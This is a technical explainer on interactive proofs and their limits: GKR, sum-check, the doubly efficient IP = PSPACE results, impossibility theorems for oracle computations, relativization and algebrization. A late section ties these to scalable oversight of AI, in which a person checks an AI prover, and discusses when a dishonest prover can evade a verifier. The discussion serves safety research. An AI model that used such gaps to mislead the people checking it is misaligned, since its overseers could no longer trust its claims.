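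In general, the labels in layer i + 1 have k bits, the two points lie in a k-dimensional space, and q has degree at most k. If either of the prover's two values is false, q is not the true polynomial, so it agrees with the true one at no more than k values of t. Merging therefore replaces a false claim with a true one with probability at most k/|F|.

The parties now apply the layer equation to W̃₁(11) and repeat. If the claim about one layer is false, the claim about the next is almost certainly false too, so the verifier can safely accept the first claim if the second is true. At layer D the gate values are the input x itself (3, 5, 2 and 4 in the example), and the verifier can compute the extension of x at the required point in time proportional to n, the length of x. If the result matches the prover's last claim, the verifier accepts the output 90 without evaluating any gates.

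### What the verifier has to know about the wiring

The verifier needs the values of Aᵢ and Mᵢ at random points. These values depend only on the circuit, so the verifier can compute them before it sees the input. If the circuit has no pattern, this takes time proportional to the circuit's size. Thaler reports that most circuits with some repeated structure allow a shortcut, but that there seems to be no neat description of which circuits do. With a shortcut, the verifier can evaluate Aᵢ and Mᵢ in time proportional to log S, where S is the number of gates.

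Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum handled other circuits in two stages. They started with computations that use only logarithmic memory, for which a standard circuit with very regular wiring exists. They then considered any circuit whose description a logarithmic-memory program can generate. Evaluating Aᵢ and Mᵢ at a point for such a circuit also takes only logarithmic memory, so the verifier can have the prover do it and check the answer with the protocol from the first stage.

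Computations that apply one procedure to many items are easier to verify. Thaler gives the example of counting how many people in a database satisfy some property. If the circuit for one person has S gates and the database has B people, the full circuit has about B · S gates. The copies do not interact, so the verifier's preparation takes time proportional to S alone. If B is larger than log S, the prover takes only a constant factor more time than evaluating the circuit would. A contract procedure that applies the same question to every passage has this structure, except for its oracle gates.

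### What GKR costs, and why depth is expensive

Chen and colleagues state the resources needed for a Boolean circuit of depth D and size S with n input bits. The circuit must be *logspace-uniform*, meaning that a program with logarithmic memory can write it out.

| Resource | Cost |
|---|---|
| Soundness error | 2^(−σ) |
| Rounds | O(D · polylog S) |
| Communication | O(σ · D · polylog S) |
| Verifier time | O(σ · (n + D · polylog S)) |
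| Prover time | poly(S, σ) |

Here "polylog S" means some fixed power of log S, "poly" means a polynomial, and O(…) omits constant factors. A single run has a constant soundness error. The parties choose σ and run the protocol σ times in parallel, which reduces the error to 2^(−σ). This multiplies the communication and running times by σ but doesn't change the number of rounds.

The verifier's time grows only logarithmically with the circuit's size but linearly with its depth, because each layer needs its own sum-check. For example, a circuit of depth 30 might have about a million gates in each layer below the output gate. Gate labels then have 20 bits, so each layer takes 40 rounds of sum-check and one message to merge the two claims. For the whole circuit of about 30 million gates, the prover sends 1,231 messages, including the claimed output. Over the field modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, the error probabilities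 from all the layers add up to less than 1 in 10¹⁴.

If the same 30 million gates were arranged as a long chain with two gates per layer, the circuit would have a depth of 15 million. Each layer takes two rounds of sum-check and one merging message, so the prover would send about 45 million messages. The verifier would do less work by evaluating the circuit itself.

A circuit's depth measures how much of a computation has to happen in sequence. A search that examines a million records independently and then combines the results can have a wide, shallow circuit. If each step of a T-step program depends on the previous one, translating the program directly gives a circuit of depth at least about T.

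We can turn such a program into a shallow circuit if it uses little memory. With s bits of memory, it has roughly 2^s possible states. Consider a matrix with a row and a column for each state, and a 1 wherever the program goes from the row's state to the column's state in one step. Squaring this matrix shows where the program gets in two steps, squaring the result shows where it gets in four, and log T squarings cover T steps. As Thaler explains, the circuit for this has depth only about s · log T, but its size is a polynomial in 2^s. If s is about log n, this size is polynomial in n and the honest prover can feasibly evaluate the circuit. With 1,000 bits of memory, the matrix would have more than 10⁶⁰⁰ entries.

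### The honest prover's cost for long computations

Neither circuit works well for long computations that use a moderate amount of memory. Let T be the number of steps, and let S now be the number of bits of memory. If the circuit follows the program step by step, the verifier's time grows with T. If it is the flattened circuit, Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai note in *Efficiently Batching Unambiguous Interactive Proofs* (2025) that the prover's time is 2^O(S). That improves on the proofs from around 1990, which needed 2^Ω(S log S), but it can still be far more than T. For 1,000 bits of memory and a billion steps, the prover's time is a number with hundreds of digits, while T has only ten.

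A fully doubly efficient version of IP = PSPACE would have a prover whose time is polynomial in T and a verifier whose time is polynomial in n, for every computation with polynomial memory. Researchers have reached this for longer and longer running times:

| Result | Longest running time T |
|---|---|
| Reingold, Rothblum and Rothblum (2016) | n^O((log n)^δ), for a small constant δ > 0 |
| Berger, Goyal, Hong and Kalai (2025) | n^O(√(log n / log log n)) |
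| Chen, Hong, Kalai and Xi (2026) | n^O(log n) |

The last line is the main theorem of *Towards a Doubly Efficient IP = PSPACE* (Chen, Hong and colleagues, June 2026). Before this paper, nobody had such a proof system for running times between the second and third bounds. The paper's general theorem covers any T and S, with a prover time polynomial in T and S and a verifier time of roughly S² · 2^O(√log T). When T = n^O(log n), √log T is proportional to log n, so the verifier's time is polynomial in n. Like GKR, the protocol is a proof and not merely an argument.

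It starts by cutting the computation into shorter stretches. The prover supplies the contents of the memory at regular intervals, which turns one claim about T steps into λ claims about T/λ steps each. If the original claim is false, at least one of the shorter claims is false. There may be only one false claim, and a verifier that samples a few stretches would probably miss it.

To make the error easier to find, Chen, Hong and colleagues treat k computations at once. They imagine a table with one row per computation, which lists the memory contents that an honest run would produce at each interval. The prover sends a short checksum of every column, and any two tables with the same checksums differ in at least 2d + 1 rows. If one of the k claims is false, there are two possibilities:

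- Every table that matches the prover's checksums differs from the honest one in more than d rows. Errors are then common enough for a sampling procedure to find them.
- Some matching table differs from the honest one in at most d rows. There can be only one such table, so the checksums have tied the prover to it. At least one stretch in it is false. The verifier checks the shorter stretches by the same method and ends up with a test that this table almost certainly fails.

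In both cases, every table that matches the checksums and passes the test differs in more than d rows from the table an honest prover would produce. The parties then use an interactive proof of proximity, in which the verifier reads only a few rows and is guaranteed to catch a cheating prover with high probability only if many rows would have to change. They repeat the procedure on the roughly k/d computations that are left to check. The square root in the verifier's time comes from balancing two kinds of repetition, one that shortens the stretches and one that reduces their number. Setting λ and d to 2^√(log T) keeps the total number of repetitions within 2^O(√log T).

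If a computation's memory use S is around √T or more, where T is its running time, the factor S² means the verifier gains nothing over rerunning it.

Very long computations also remain out of reach. A program with polynomial memory can run for 2ⁿ steps, and the verifier's time would then contain a factor of about 2^√n, which is not polynomial. The two earlier results built a protocol for proving many statements together and used it as a ready-made component. Chen, Hong and colleagues point out that getting past running times of n^O(log n) this way would require a protocol that proves k statements with barely more communication than one, which they expect to be hard to construct. They believe their own construction, which doesn't use such a component, is a more promising route, but they leave longer running times as an open problem.

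## Why do these proofs fail for an arbitrary oracle?

When the polynomial encodes the answers of an arbitrary oracle, sum-check fails at its last step, where the verifier must evaluate the polynomial at a random point. The verifier has no formula for that value, and the point almost never corresponds to a query the oracle can answer.

### The value that the verifier cannot get

For example, suppose an oracle O answers two-bit questions, giving 0 (no) to 01 and 1 (yes) to 00, 10 and 11. The prover falsely claims that all four answers are yes and therefore sum to 4. The prover and verifier run sum-check modulo 97 on the multilinear extension of O, which is 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂.

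The prover behaves as if the answer to 01 were yes. The extension would then be the constant 1, so the prover sends the constant 2 in round 1 and the constant 1 in round 2. Both messages pass, because 2 + 2 = 4 and 1 + 1 = 2. If the challenges are 10 and 20, the prover ends by claiming that the extension equals 1 at (10, 20). The true value is 84, so a verifier that could compute it would reject.

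But the verifier can only compute it from O's answers, as the weighted sum

74·O(00) + 14·O(01) + 4·O(10) + 6·O(11).

This is 84 with the real answers and 98, which is 1 modulo 97, with the prover's answers. The two results differ only because of the answer to question 01. A verifier that skips this question cannot distinguish the two cases, and one that asks all four questions could have added up the answers without a prover.

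Letting the oracle accept field elements as questions does not help. An arbitrary oracle can return anything at (10, 20), because no rule relates that answer to the other four. If it returned a random field element, that element would be correct with probability 1/97. The same problem arises in GKR at every layer that contains an oracle gate.

### Flipping one answer

The following argument shows that, for some computations, every single-prover protocol needs many queries, whether or not it uses polynomials.

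Let the computation ask ℓ fixed questions and output 1 if the number of yes answers is odd. This output is the *parity* of the answers. Let O be a *random oracle*, which means that a coin toss determines the answer to each question and the answer never changes afterwards. Suppose the number of yes answers is even, but the prover wants the verifier to believe that it is odd. The prover can cheat as follows:

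1. It picks one of the ℓ questions at random.
2. It imagines an altered oracle O′, which gives the opposite answer to that question and agrees with O everywhere else.
3. It does exactly what an honest prover would do if the oracle were O′.

The claim is true for O′, so a verifier that queried O′ would accept. The actual verifier queries O, but its interaction with the prover is the same as it would be with O′ unless it asks the question whose answer was flipped.

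One might worry that the prover's messages give away which question that is. They depend only on O′, and O′ is just another list of random answers, this time with odd parity. Flipping any one of its ℓ answers would give an oracle with even parity, and all ℓ of these oracles were equally likely to be the real one. The prover's messages therefore contain no clue, and q queries find the flipped question with probability at most q/ℓ. If the verifier always accepts true claims, then on average over random oracles

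soundness error ≥ 1 − q/ℓ.

For ℓ = 1,000,000 answers and q = 1,000 queries, the verifier detects the cheat with probability at most 0.1% and otherwise accepts the false claim. Running the protocol 20 times takes 20,000 queries and raises the chance of detection to at most 2%, because the prover can flip the same answer every time. To reduce the soundness error to one half, the verifier needs 500,000 queries. The bound holds no matter how long the verifier runs or how long the prover's messages are.

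The average over oracles matters because, if the oracle were known in advance, the verifier's program could contain the correct parity.

Cryptography doesn't stop this cheat, because cheating takes almost no extra computing power. The prover runs the honest strategy, makes the same oracle queries and reverses one answer when it comes up. If the honest prover runs in polynomial time, so does the cheating one. A protocol could require the prover to send a cryptographic fingerprint of all its answers before the verifier asks anything, but the prover would fingerprint the altered list. It never has to find two lists with the same fingerprint, which is the task the cryptographic assumption rules out.

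The same limit applies to the contract example, even though lawyers' answers are not coin tosses. Suppose the lawyers would reject exactly one of the 4,000 passages, which could be any of them, and the prover behaves as it would if they approved every passage. Until the verifier asks about the bad passage, nothing it sees depends on where that passage is, so 40 queries find it with probability at most 1% on average over its possible positions. Without a further assumption about the lawyers or the procedure, a conversation with the prover is therefore no better than spot-checking 40 random passages.

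Chen and colleagues describe the obstacle as instability, because the output depends on every oracle answer being correct. The cheat also requires that one oracle answer can change while all the others stay the same.

### Relativization

Theorems about *relativization* make this precise. A result relativizes if it stays true when all the parties can query the same oracle, whatever that oracle is. A single oracle for which a statement is false shows that the statement doesn't relativize. Every proof of the statement must then contain a step that fails for that oracle.

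Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* traces this use of oracles to a 1975 paper by Baker, Gill and Solovay. They found one oracle for which P = NP and another for which P ≠ NP, where P is the class of problems a computer can solve in polynomial time and NP is the class of problems whose solutions it can check in polynomial time. Since nearly all the techniques known at the time relativized, they concluded that those techniques could not settle whether P = NP.

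The class co-NP contains claims that something does not exist, for instance that a formula has no satisfying assignment. In *Are there interactive protocols for co-NP languages?*, Sipser and Fortnow (1988) constructed an oracle A for which some problem in co-NP^A has no interactive proof, even if the honest prover has unlimited computing power. The superscript means that the machines may query A. Sipser and Fortnow also conjectured that some co-NP problems have no interactive proof even without an oracle.

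A year later, Lund and colleagues refuted that conjecture with sum-check. Their theorem does not contradict the one about A, because arithmetization needs a formula and A does not have one. Before this, many researchers had taken conflicting oracle results as a sign that a problem was too hard to solve. In 1984, John Hopcroft wrote that nobody had yet solved a problem of this kind.

### Almost every oracle

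Sipser and Fortnow's theorem concerns one specially constructed oracle, so it leaves open whether the same failure occurs for typical oracles. Chang, Chor and colleagues (1992) showed in *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* that it does, since IP^A is strictly smaller than PSPACE^A with probability 1 for a random oracle A.

The proof uses the parity of all the oracle's answers to n-bit questions. A program can compute this parity with little memory by going through the questions one at a time, so the problem is in PSPACE^A. Flipping any one answer changes the parity, but the verifier runs in polynomial time and can check only a small fraction of the 2ⁿ answers when n is large. For n = 100, a million queries would have less than a 1 in 10²⁴ chance of finding a single flipped answer.

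This shows that a given verifier fails often, but the theorem is that for almost every oracle no verifier works at all. To prove it, Chang and colleagues group the oracles into pairs that differ in a single answer, chosen so that the verifier rarely queries it. For most pairs, the verifier is wrong about at least one of the two oracles, so once n is large enough, it is right for at most two thirds of oracles. Repeating the argument at k widely spaced values of n shows that the fraction of oracles for which it is always right is at most (2/3)ᵏ, which tends to zero as k grows. Since one can list all possible verifiers in a sequence, the probability that any of them works is also zero.

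The paper also proves two stronger versions. First, for a random oracle A, with probability 1 even some problem in co-NP^A has no interactive proof. Second, without an oracle, several cooperating provers who cannot communicate with one another can convince a polynomial-time verifier of every claim in NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time, but with a random oracle they cannot.

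All of these theorems require a clear gap between the verifier's probabilities of accepting true and false claims. In Chang and colleagues' definition, the verifier accepts true claims with probability above 2/3 and false ones with probability below 1/3. If both thresholds are 1/2 instead, so that the gap can be arbitrarily small, a single prover is enough for all of PSPACE^A, for every oracle A.

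The protocol behind this result can be illustrated with the parity of 2²⁰ (1,048,576) oracle answers. The prover states the parity of the first half of the answers. The verifier tosses a coin to choose one half and asks the prover to split that half in the same way. After 20 rounds only one question is left, and the verifier puts it to the oracle. If the original claim is false, the claim about at least one half is false at every stage, so the verifier ends up with a false claim about a single answer with probability at least 1 in 1,048,576. The argument with the flipped answer shows that no protocol with one query can guarantee more. So a prover can help the verifier check an arbitrary oracle computation with one query, but the chance of catching a lie is too small to be useful.

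Chang and colleagues mainly aimed to refute Bennett and Gill's hypothesis that relations between complexity classes that hold for almost all oracles also hold without an oracle. IP = PSPACE is a counterexample. Fortnow argues that nobody should have believed the hypothesis, because a random oracle contains a lot of information and one can design a problem to exploit it. Theorems about random oracles are thus poor evidence about computations that consult no oracle. That objection does not apply when the oracle is part of the computation, as it is for the contract.

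### Long written proofs

In a *probabilistically checkable proof* (PCP), the prover instead writes down a very long proof, which the verifier spot-checks. The prover must finish the proof before the verifier reads any of it, so it cannot adapt its answers to the verifier's questions. For computations without an oracle, the verifier only needs to read a constant number of positions in the proof, however long the computation is.

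Chiesa and Liu (2020), in *On the Impossibility of Probabilistic Proofs in Relativized Worlds*, asked whether PCPs offer any saving when the computation queries a random oracle. They consider computations of t steps and write o(t) for any quantity that grows more slowly than t. They prove two statements for every t, each of which holds with probability 1 over the choice of oracle:

- Some deterministic t-step computations have no PCP whose verifier runs in time o(t).
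- Some nondeterministic t-step computations have no PCP whose verifier reads only o(t) positions of the proof, even if the verifier's running time can be any polynomial in t.

A nondeterministic computation tests whether some hidden string, called a *witness*, has a required property, such as satisfying a given formula. In both statements, the verifier can improve on the obvious method by at most a constant factor. The obvious method is to rerun the computation if it is deterministic, and to read the whole witness if it is nondeterministic.

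These limits also apply to interactive proofs and to *interactive oracle proofs*, in which the prover sends several long messages and the verifier reads a few positions of each. Chiesa and Liu prove similar limits for nondeterministic computations with some structured oracles, including random low-degree polynomials.

Chiesa and Liu were interested in cryptographic hash functions, which produce short fingerprints of files. Suppose someone wants to prove that applying a hash function n times to a secret input gives a certain output. If PCPs worked for arbitrary oracles, the hash function could be the oracle, and the resources needed for the proof would not depend on how complicated the function is. Instead, engineers have had to design special hash functions that simple arithmetic circuits can compute. Chiesa and Liu regard their theorems as strong evidence that this work is unavoidable.

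### Provers with limited computing power

A PCP must withstand every cheating prover, but an argument need only withstand computationally bounded ones, so these theorems don't rule out arguments. *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (Barbara, Chiesa and Guan, 2024) rules out succinct arguments for computations that query an oracle in the random oracle model (ROM), where all parties can query the same random oracle.

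Barbara and colleagues could not simply reuse the earlier proofs because arguments differ from PCPs in two ways. First, Chiesa and Liu's PCPs have to work for almost every oracle, whereas an argument only needs a small probability of error on average over oracles, so it may fail completely on a rare set of them. Second, contradicting the soundness of an argument requires a cheating prover that makes a feasible number of queries. Barbara and colleagues' cheating prover runs the honest prover and reverses one of the oracle's answers. It works for typical oracles, and it has the same number of queries and running time as the honest prover.

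Their theorems allow a probability of error of up to one third on true claims and on false ones. For every running time t, with a random oracle:

- Some deterministic t-step computations have no argument whose verifier makes only o(t) oracle queries. The verifier's running time and the length of the prover's messages may be polynomial in t.
- Some nondeterministic t-step computations have no argument in which the prover sends only o(t) bits. The verifier may make a number of oracle queries that is polynomial in t.

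Both hold whether the prover sends a single message or exchanges many rounds of messages with the verifier, and even if the argument only has to withstand polynomial-time provers. In the parity example, a verifier that may wrongly accept or wrongly reject with probability one third still needs more than 333,000 queries for a million answers.

The nondeterministic case needs a different cheat, because a verifier with that many queries could compute the parity itself. Barbara and colleagues use a problem with 2ᵗ candidate witnesses, each with its own set of roughly t questions. A candidate is valid if the oracle's answers to all its questions begin with 0. When no candidate is valid, a cheating prover can pick a candidate at random and pretend that the oracle's answers to its questions all begin with 0. To expose this, the verifier has to ask one of that candidate's questions, but o(t) bits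 from the prover are too few to identify one candidate among 2ᵗ. Across all the messages the prover could send, the verifier would ask only 2^o(t) different questions, so it would never examine most candidates.

Cryptographers had wanted to use arguments of this kind to prove that a long computation is correct, updating the proof as the computation runs. Each new proof would cover the latest steps and a check of the previous proof. That check queries a hash function, which theorists model as a random oracle.

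### Must a result relativize to matter for AI safety?

In 2025, Irving and Marshall, of the alignment team at the UK AI Security Institute, proposed a rule of thumb. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) quote it in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* as "in order to be relevant to AI safety, an interactive proof result must relativize". By this standard, IP = PSPACE is not relevant to AI safety, despite its importance in complexity theory.

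Irving and Marshall's reason is that in AI safety the verifier is ultimately a person, and people resemble oracles. We can ask them questions, but we can't write them down as Boolean circuits or extend their answers to points of a finite field. Guan and colleagues' reason is that nobody knows what capabilities future AI systems will have. A result that holds for every oracle would still hold if the parties gained access to a powerful new problem solver.

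Irving and Marshall present the rule as a heuristic. They have not defined exactly what counts as a non-relativizing result, and they accept that someone may find a useful application that breaks the rule. They think this could be welcome, because techniques that do not relativize are often stronger. The rule covers only settings where something like human judgment does the verifying. If a program can decide whether an answer is right, its code can be arithmetized and the classical protocols apply.

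Relativizing is not enough to make a protocol safe. A single oracle that both sides can query represents human intuition and its limits, but not the limits of the AI system's own intuition. An AI system may have good reason to believe a claim without being able to break it down into steps that a person could check.

The heuristic is most convincing as a warning about protocols that assume nothing about the people they consult. The impossibility theorems do not show that human judgment behaves like a random oracle. Someone who changes their mind about what "delivery" means will probably change their answers to several related questions, whereas the parity cheat requires one answer to change while the others stay the same. A protocol might be able to use such connections if we could describe them precisely. It would then work only for oracles with that structure, so it would not relativize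 in the strict sense, and its relevance would depend on whether people's answers have that structure.

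## What changes when the oracle is itself a low-degree polynomial?

A cheating prover can defeat any protocol for an arbitrary oracle by changing one answer and leaving all the others alone. This is impossible if the oracle O must be a polynomial of total degree at most d over a field F, and the parties may query it at any field point. Two different polynomials of this kind agree on at most a fraction d/|F| of all points, so a function that differs from O at a single point is not one of them. Barbara and colleagues say that their impossibility proof for random oracles does not carry over because the result may no longer be a possible oracle after their cheating prover alters an answer.

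The prover could instead pretend that the oracle is another low-degree polynomial, O′, which gives the answer the prover needs. But O′ differs from O almost everywhere, so one query to O at a random point almost certainly exposes the change if the verifier knows the value of O′ there.

In the earlier example with four answers, the prover falsely claimed that the answer to question 01 was yes. At the end of sum-check, it claimed that the oracle's extension, 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂ modulo 97, equals 1 at the point (10, 20). If the oracle accepts field points, the verifier queries it there, receives 84 and rejects.

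### The total of a million answers

Suppose the oracle O is a multilinear polynomial over the integers modulo 2⁶¹ − 1 that answers each 20-bit question with 1 for yes or 0 for no. The prover claims a value for the sum of all 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 answers, and the parties check it by running sum-check on O itself. The prover sends a linear polynomial in each of the 20 rounds, for a total of 40 field elements. The verifier then queries O once, at the random point (r₁, …, r₂₀). Because O has 20 variables, each of degree 1, the soundness error is at most 20/(2⁶¹ − 1), or less than 1 in 10¹⁷.

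The verifier can also use the total to determine whether the number of yes answers is odd. Checking this for a random oracle with a soundness error of one half takes at least 524,288 queries.

The verifier doesn't need a prover for this total. *The Black-Box Query Complexity of Polynomial Summation* (Juma, Rackoff and colleagues, 2007) observes that the sum of a multilinear polynomial over all n-bit points is 2ⁿ times its value at the point whose coordinates are all 1/2. At that point every entry of the table has the same weight, (1/2)ⁿ, so the value is the average of the entries. Modulo 2⁶¹ − 1, 1/2 is 2⁶⁰, because doubling 2⁶⁰ gives 2⁶¹, which leaves remainder 1. The verifier can therefore query the oracle at (2⁶⁰, …, 2⁶⁰) and multiply the result by 2²⁰ to get the total with no chance of error.

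### When the verifier needs a prover

The shortcut fails if the polynomial may have degree 2 in each variable. Juma and colleagues prove that an algorithm that finds the total for every such polynomial needs 2ⁿ queries in the worst case, as many as it takes to query every Boolean point and add up the values. This holds over any field, even if the algorithm chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers.

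The proof treats the polynomial's 3ⁿ coefficients as unknowns. Each query reveals one weighted sum of the coefficients, and the total is another such sum. Unless the total is a linear combination of the sums already revealed, each field element is the total for equally many of the polynomials consistent with the answers. An algorithm is then right for a fraction 1/|F| of those polynomials, which is no better than guessing.

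The only other way the algorithm can succeed is to use k fixed points and k fixed weights such that the weighted sum of the polynomial's values at those points always equals the total. To rule this out for k below 2ⁿ, Juma and colleagues replace the values 0 and 1 by 1 and −1, which is possible in any field where 1 and −1 differ. They then consider the 2ⁿ products of distinct variables, such as x₁x₃. Multiplying two of these products and summing over all points with coordinates 1 or −1 gives 2ⁿ if the two products are the same and 0 if they differ. The weighted sum must give the same results, because the multiplied products have degree at most 2 in each variable. The 2ⁿ products must therefore have linearly independent lists of values at the k points. This requires k to be at least 2ⁿ, because at most k lists of length k can be independent. A separate argument covers fields where 1 = −1.

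With a prover's help, the verifier needs only one oracle query for the same polynomials. For a polynomial in 20 variables with degree 2 in each, the prover sends 60 coefficients and the soundness error is at most 40/(2⁶¹ − 1).

| Oracle over 20 variables | Prover | Queries needed for the total |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary | Yes | At least 524,288, for a soundness error of one half |
| Degree 2 in each variable | No | 1,048,576 |
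| Degree 2 in each variable | Yes | 1 |
| Multilinear | No | 1 |

Juma and colleagues' polynomials may take any value at the Boolean points, whereas a yes-or-no oracle takes only the values 0 and 1 there. Aaronson and Wigderson's *Algebrization* extends the lower bounds to yes-or-no oracles. Suppose an algorithm has queried t field points. Some multilinear polynomial is zero at all of them and has any chosen values at 2ⁿ − t of the Boolean points. It may have values other than 0 and 1 at the remaining t Boolean points, so they multiply it by a second multilinear polynomial that corrects those values. The product has degree at most 2 in each variable. An algorithm that has seen only zeros therefore can't tell whether the oracle has the value 1 at one Boolean point or at none. If the extension were multilinear, one query would be enough to tell.

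### Oracle gates in GKR

Most computations do more than add up oracle answers. GKR can handle their ordinary gates, but it needs a layer equation for the oracle gates. The equation below was derived for this explanation and is not a published theorem. It builds on Aaronson and Wigderson's observation that the verifier can query the extended oracle at the final step when sum-check runs on a formula with oracle gates.

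Place all the oracle gates of one level in a single layer and label them with s-bit strings g. Every question has m bits. Let Wⱼ(g) be the bit on the j-th input wire of gate g, and let V(g) be the oracle's answer. As before, a tilde marks the multilinear extension. Then

Ṽ(r) = Σ eq(r, g) · O(W̃₁(g), …, W̃ₘ(g)),

where g runs over all s-bit labels and eq(r, g) is the weight that appeared earlier as χ_g(r). The equation holds at every point for the same reason as GKR's own layer equation: both sides are multilinear in r and agree whenever r is the label of a gate.

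The equation lets the parties replace a claim about Ṽ(r) with a claim about the layer below:

1. They run sum-check on the right-hand side. If O has total degree δ, the polynomial inside the sum has degree at most δ + 1 in each variable. After s rounds, the verifier holds a random point ρ and a claimed value c for eq(r, ρ) · O(W̃₁(ρ), …, W̃ₘ(ρ)).
2. The prover sends m field elements w₁, …, wₘ, which should be the values W̃₁(ρ), …, W̃ₘ(ρ). The verifier computes eq(r, ρ), queries O at (w₁, …, wₘ) and checks that the product is c.
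3. The verifier merges the m claims about wires into one. It treats the wire number j as part of the label, so that all the wire values form a single table W(j, g). It then picks a random point τ and computes Σ χⱼ(τ)wⱼ, which should equal W̃(τ, ρ).
4. The parties run a second sum-check on W̃(τ, ρ) = Σ L(τ, ρ, b) · Ṽ′(b). Here b runs over the gates in the layer below, Ṽ′ is the extension of their values, and L is the extension of the function that is 1 when gate b feeds wire j of gate g. This leaves one claim about one value of Ṽ′.

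The layer takes one oracle query, however many oracle gates it contains.

The prover supplies the coordinates of the query, so it could choose a point where the oracle gives a convenient answer, but to do so it must give a false value for at least one wire. The merged claim is then also false, except with probability at most k/|F|, where k is the number of bits in a wire number.

For example, take the oracle 1 − x₂ + x₁x₂ modulo 97 and a layer with two gates. Gate 0 queries the oracle at 10 and gets 1, while gate 1 queries it at 01 and gets 0. The wires then have the extensions W̃₁(g) = 1 − g and W̃₂(g) = g. The prover claims that both answers are 1, so it must defend Ṽ(5) = 1, although the true value is −4. It sends the line 9X − 4, which passes the sum check because its values at 0 and 1 are −4 and 5, which add up to 1. The verifier sends the challenge 2, where the line equals 14. Since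 eq(5, 2) is also 14, the oracle must return 1 for the verifier to accept. The true wire values at 2 are −1 and 2. If the prover sends those, the oracle returns −3 and the verifier rejects.

The prover could send 1 and 2 instead, and the oracle check would pass because O(1, 2) = 1. The verifier then picks τ = 3 and merges the two wire claims into the claim that W̃(3, 2) = −2 · 1 + 3 · 2 = 4. The true value is −2 · (−1) + 3 · 2 = 8. If the wires come directly from the input x, the verifier can compute the true value itself and reject.

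Checking a circuit with d levels of oracle gates takes d queries, or td if the parties run the protocol t times. In a large field, one run is usually enough. Suppose a level has 2²⁰ gates that query a multilinear oracle on 20-bit inputs, and the layer below has 25-bit labels. Modulo p = 2⁶¹ − 1, the first sum-check adds at most 420/p to the soundness error, the merging at most 5/p, and the second sum-check at most 50/p, for a total of at most about 2 in 10¹⁶.

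The protocol uses no cryptography, so it is a proof and is sound even against provers with unlimited computing power. Like GKR, it suits only shallow circuits with regular wiring. The commitment-based protocol of Chen and colleagues needs only one query for all levels together, but it is an argument, so it is sound only against provers with limited computing power.

### Algebrization

In 2008, Aaronson and Wigderson introduced a version of relativization based on this kind of access. Let A be an ordinary yes-or-no oracle and Ã a low-degree extension of it. The theorem that a class C is contained in a class D *algebrizes* if C^A ⊆ D^Ã for every A and every Ã. The theorem that C is not contained in D algebrizes if C^Ã ⊄ D^A for every A and every Ã. In both cases, only one class has access to the extension, and giving that class more power makes the statement easier to satisfy.

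IP = PSPACE algebrizes. To prove that PSPACE^A ⊆ IP^Ã, Aaronson and Wigderson follow the classical proof. Arithmetizing a formula with oracle gates gives a polynomial with terms of the form Ã(z₁, …, z_k). The verifier needs to evaluate these terms only in the last step, when the z's are field elements and it can query Ã. The opposite inclusion, IP^A ⊆ PSPACE^A, holds for every oracle.

The computation being checked can query A only on Boolean inputs, while the verifier may query Ã anywhere. Fortnow had earlier wanted both sides to have the same oracle, which takes a more elaborate construction. It starts with a Boolean oracle, takes its multilinear extension, records the binary digits of the extension's values as a new Boolean oracle, extends that, and continues forever. IP = PSPACE holds relative to all the resulting oracles. Aaronson and Wigderson chose the asymmetric definition because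 it seems extremely difficult to prove separations for Fortnow's oracles.

The theorem doesn't help a verifier that can make only ordinary queries to A, so IP = PSPACE still fails Irving and Marshall's test that a result must relativize. The theorem also doesn't guarantee an efficient protocol, since it allows the verifier any polynomial number of queries and doesn't limit the honest prover's running time.

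Aaronson and Wigderson introduced the definition mainly to show how little arithmetization can prove. For some A and Ã, NP^Ã ⊆ P^A, while for others NP^A is not contained in P^Ã. An algebrizing proof that P ≠ NP would contradict the first result, and an algebrizing proof that P = NP would contradict the second, so no algebrizing proof can settle the question. Some of their barriers apply only to extensions of degree 2 in each variable. *New Algebrization Barriers to Circuit Lower Bounds* (2025) proves one of these for multilinear extensions too. That barrier concerns whether small circuits can solve every problem that randomised programs solve in exponential time.

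The definition of algebrization has weaknesses as a general theory. Aydınlıoğlu and Bach (2017), in *Affine Relativization*, point out that it does not apply to most types of statement. Two algebrizing theorems could also conceivably together imply one that does not algebrize. Neither objection affects the protocol for IP = PSPACE, which works for any verifier with access to Ã.

### Why a single message may not be enough

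Sum-check is sound only if the prover does not know the challenges in advance. A prover that sends everything in one message must therefore prepare replies to every possible challenge.

Aaronson and Wigderson's results show that having a low-degree polynomial as the oracle matters even when that polynomial is multilinear. Suppose O(c, x) is 1 if the name x is on list c and 0 otherwise, where c is 0 or 1, and the prover claims that no name is on both lists. The number of shared names is the sum of O(0, x) · O(1, x) over all names x, so the prover is claiming that this sum is 0. Sum-check reduces checking this claim to two queries, O(0, r) and O(1, r), at a random point r.

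Without a prover, the number of queries grows exponentially with the length n of a name. To see why, imagine that Alice holds list 0 and Bob holds list 1. At any field point,

O(c, x) = (1 − c) · O(0, x) + c · O(1, x).

Alice can compute the first term and Bob the second, so they can answer each query by exchanging about n · log |F| bits. A few queries would therefore take only a short conversation. Deciding whether the lists overlap was already known to require exchanging a number of bits proportional to the number of possible names, so a few queries are not enough to decide it.

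Aaronson and Wigderson use the same problem to show that, for some A and Ã, some claims of non-existence cannot be proved by any single message of polynomial length, even if the verifier can toss coins and query Ã after reading it. But sum-check gives every such claim an interactive proof. The verifier has the same access to Ã in both cases, so the difference must come from the interaction.

A probabilistically checkable proof (PCP), which contains answers to every question the verifier could ask, does not always help either. The limits that Chiesa and Liu proved for PCPs extend to some low-degree oracles. In slides on their own work, Barbara and colleagues caution that this part of the proof covers only specific polynomials, not a uniformly random one. Many computations also fall outside results of this type. Hall-Andersen and Nielsen note in *On Valiant's Conjecture* that Chiesa and Liu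 prove only that some statements about oracle computations lack such proofs.

These limits are consistent with the derivation for oracle gates, which covers shallow, deterministic circuits and saves work only if the questions are short. In the hard problem that Barbara and colleagues use for random oracles, every question contains a whole candidate witness. A verifier that followed the GKR derivation would have to read one field element for each bit of that question, so it would save no work compared with reading the witness.

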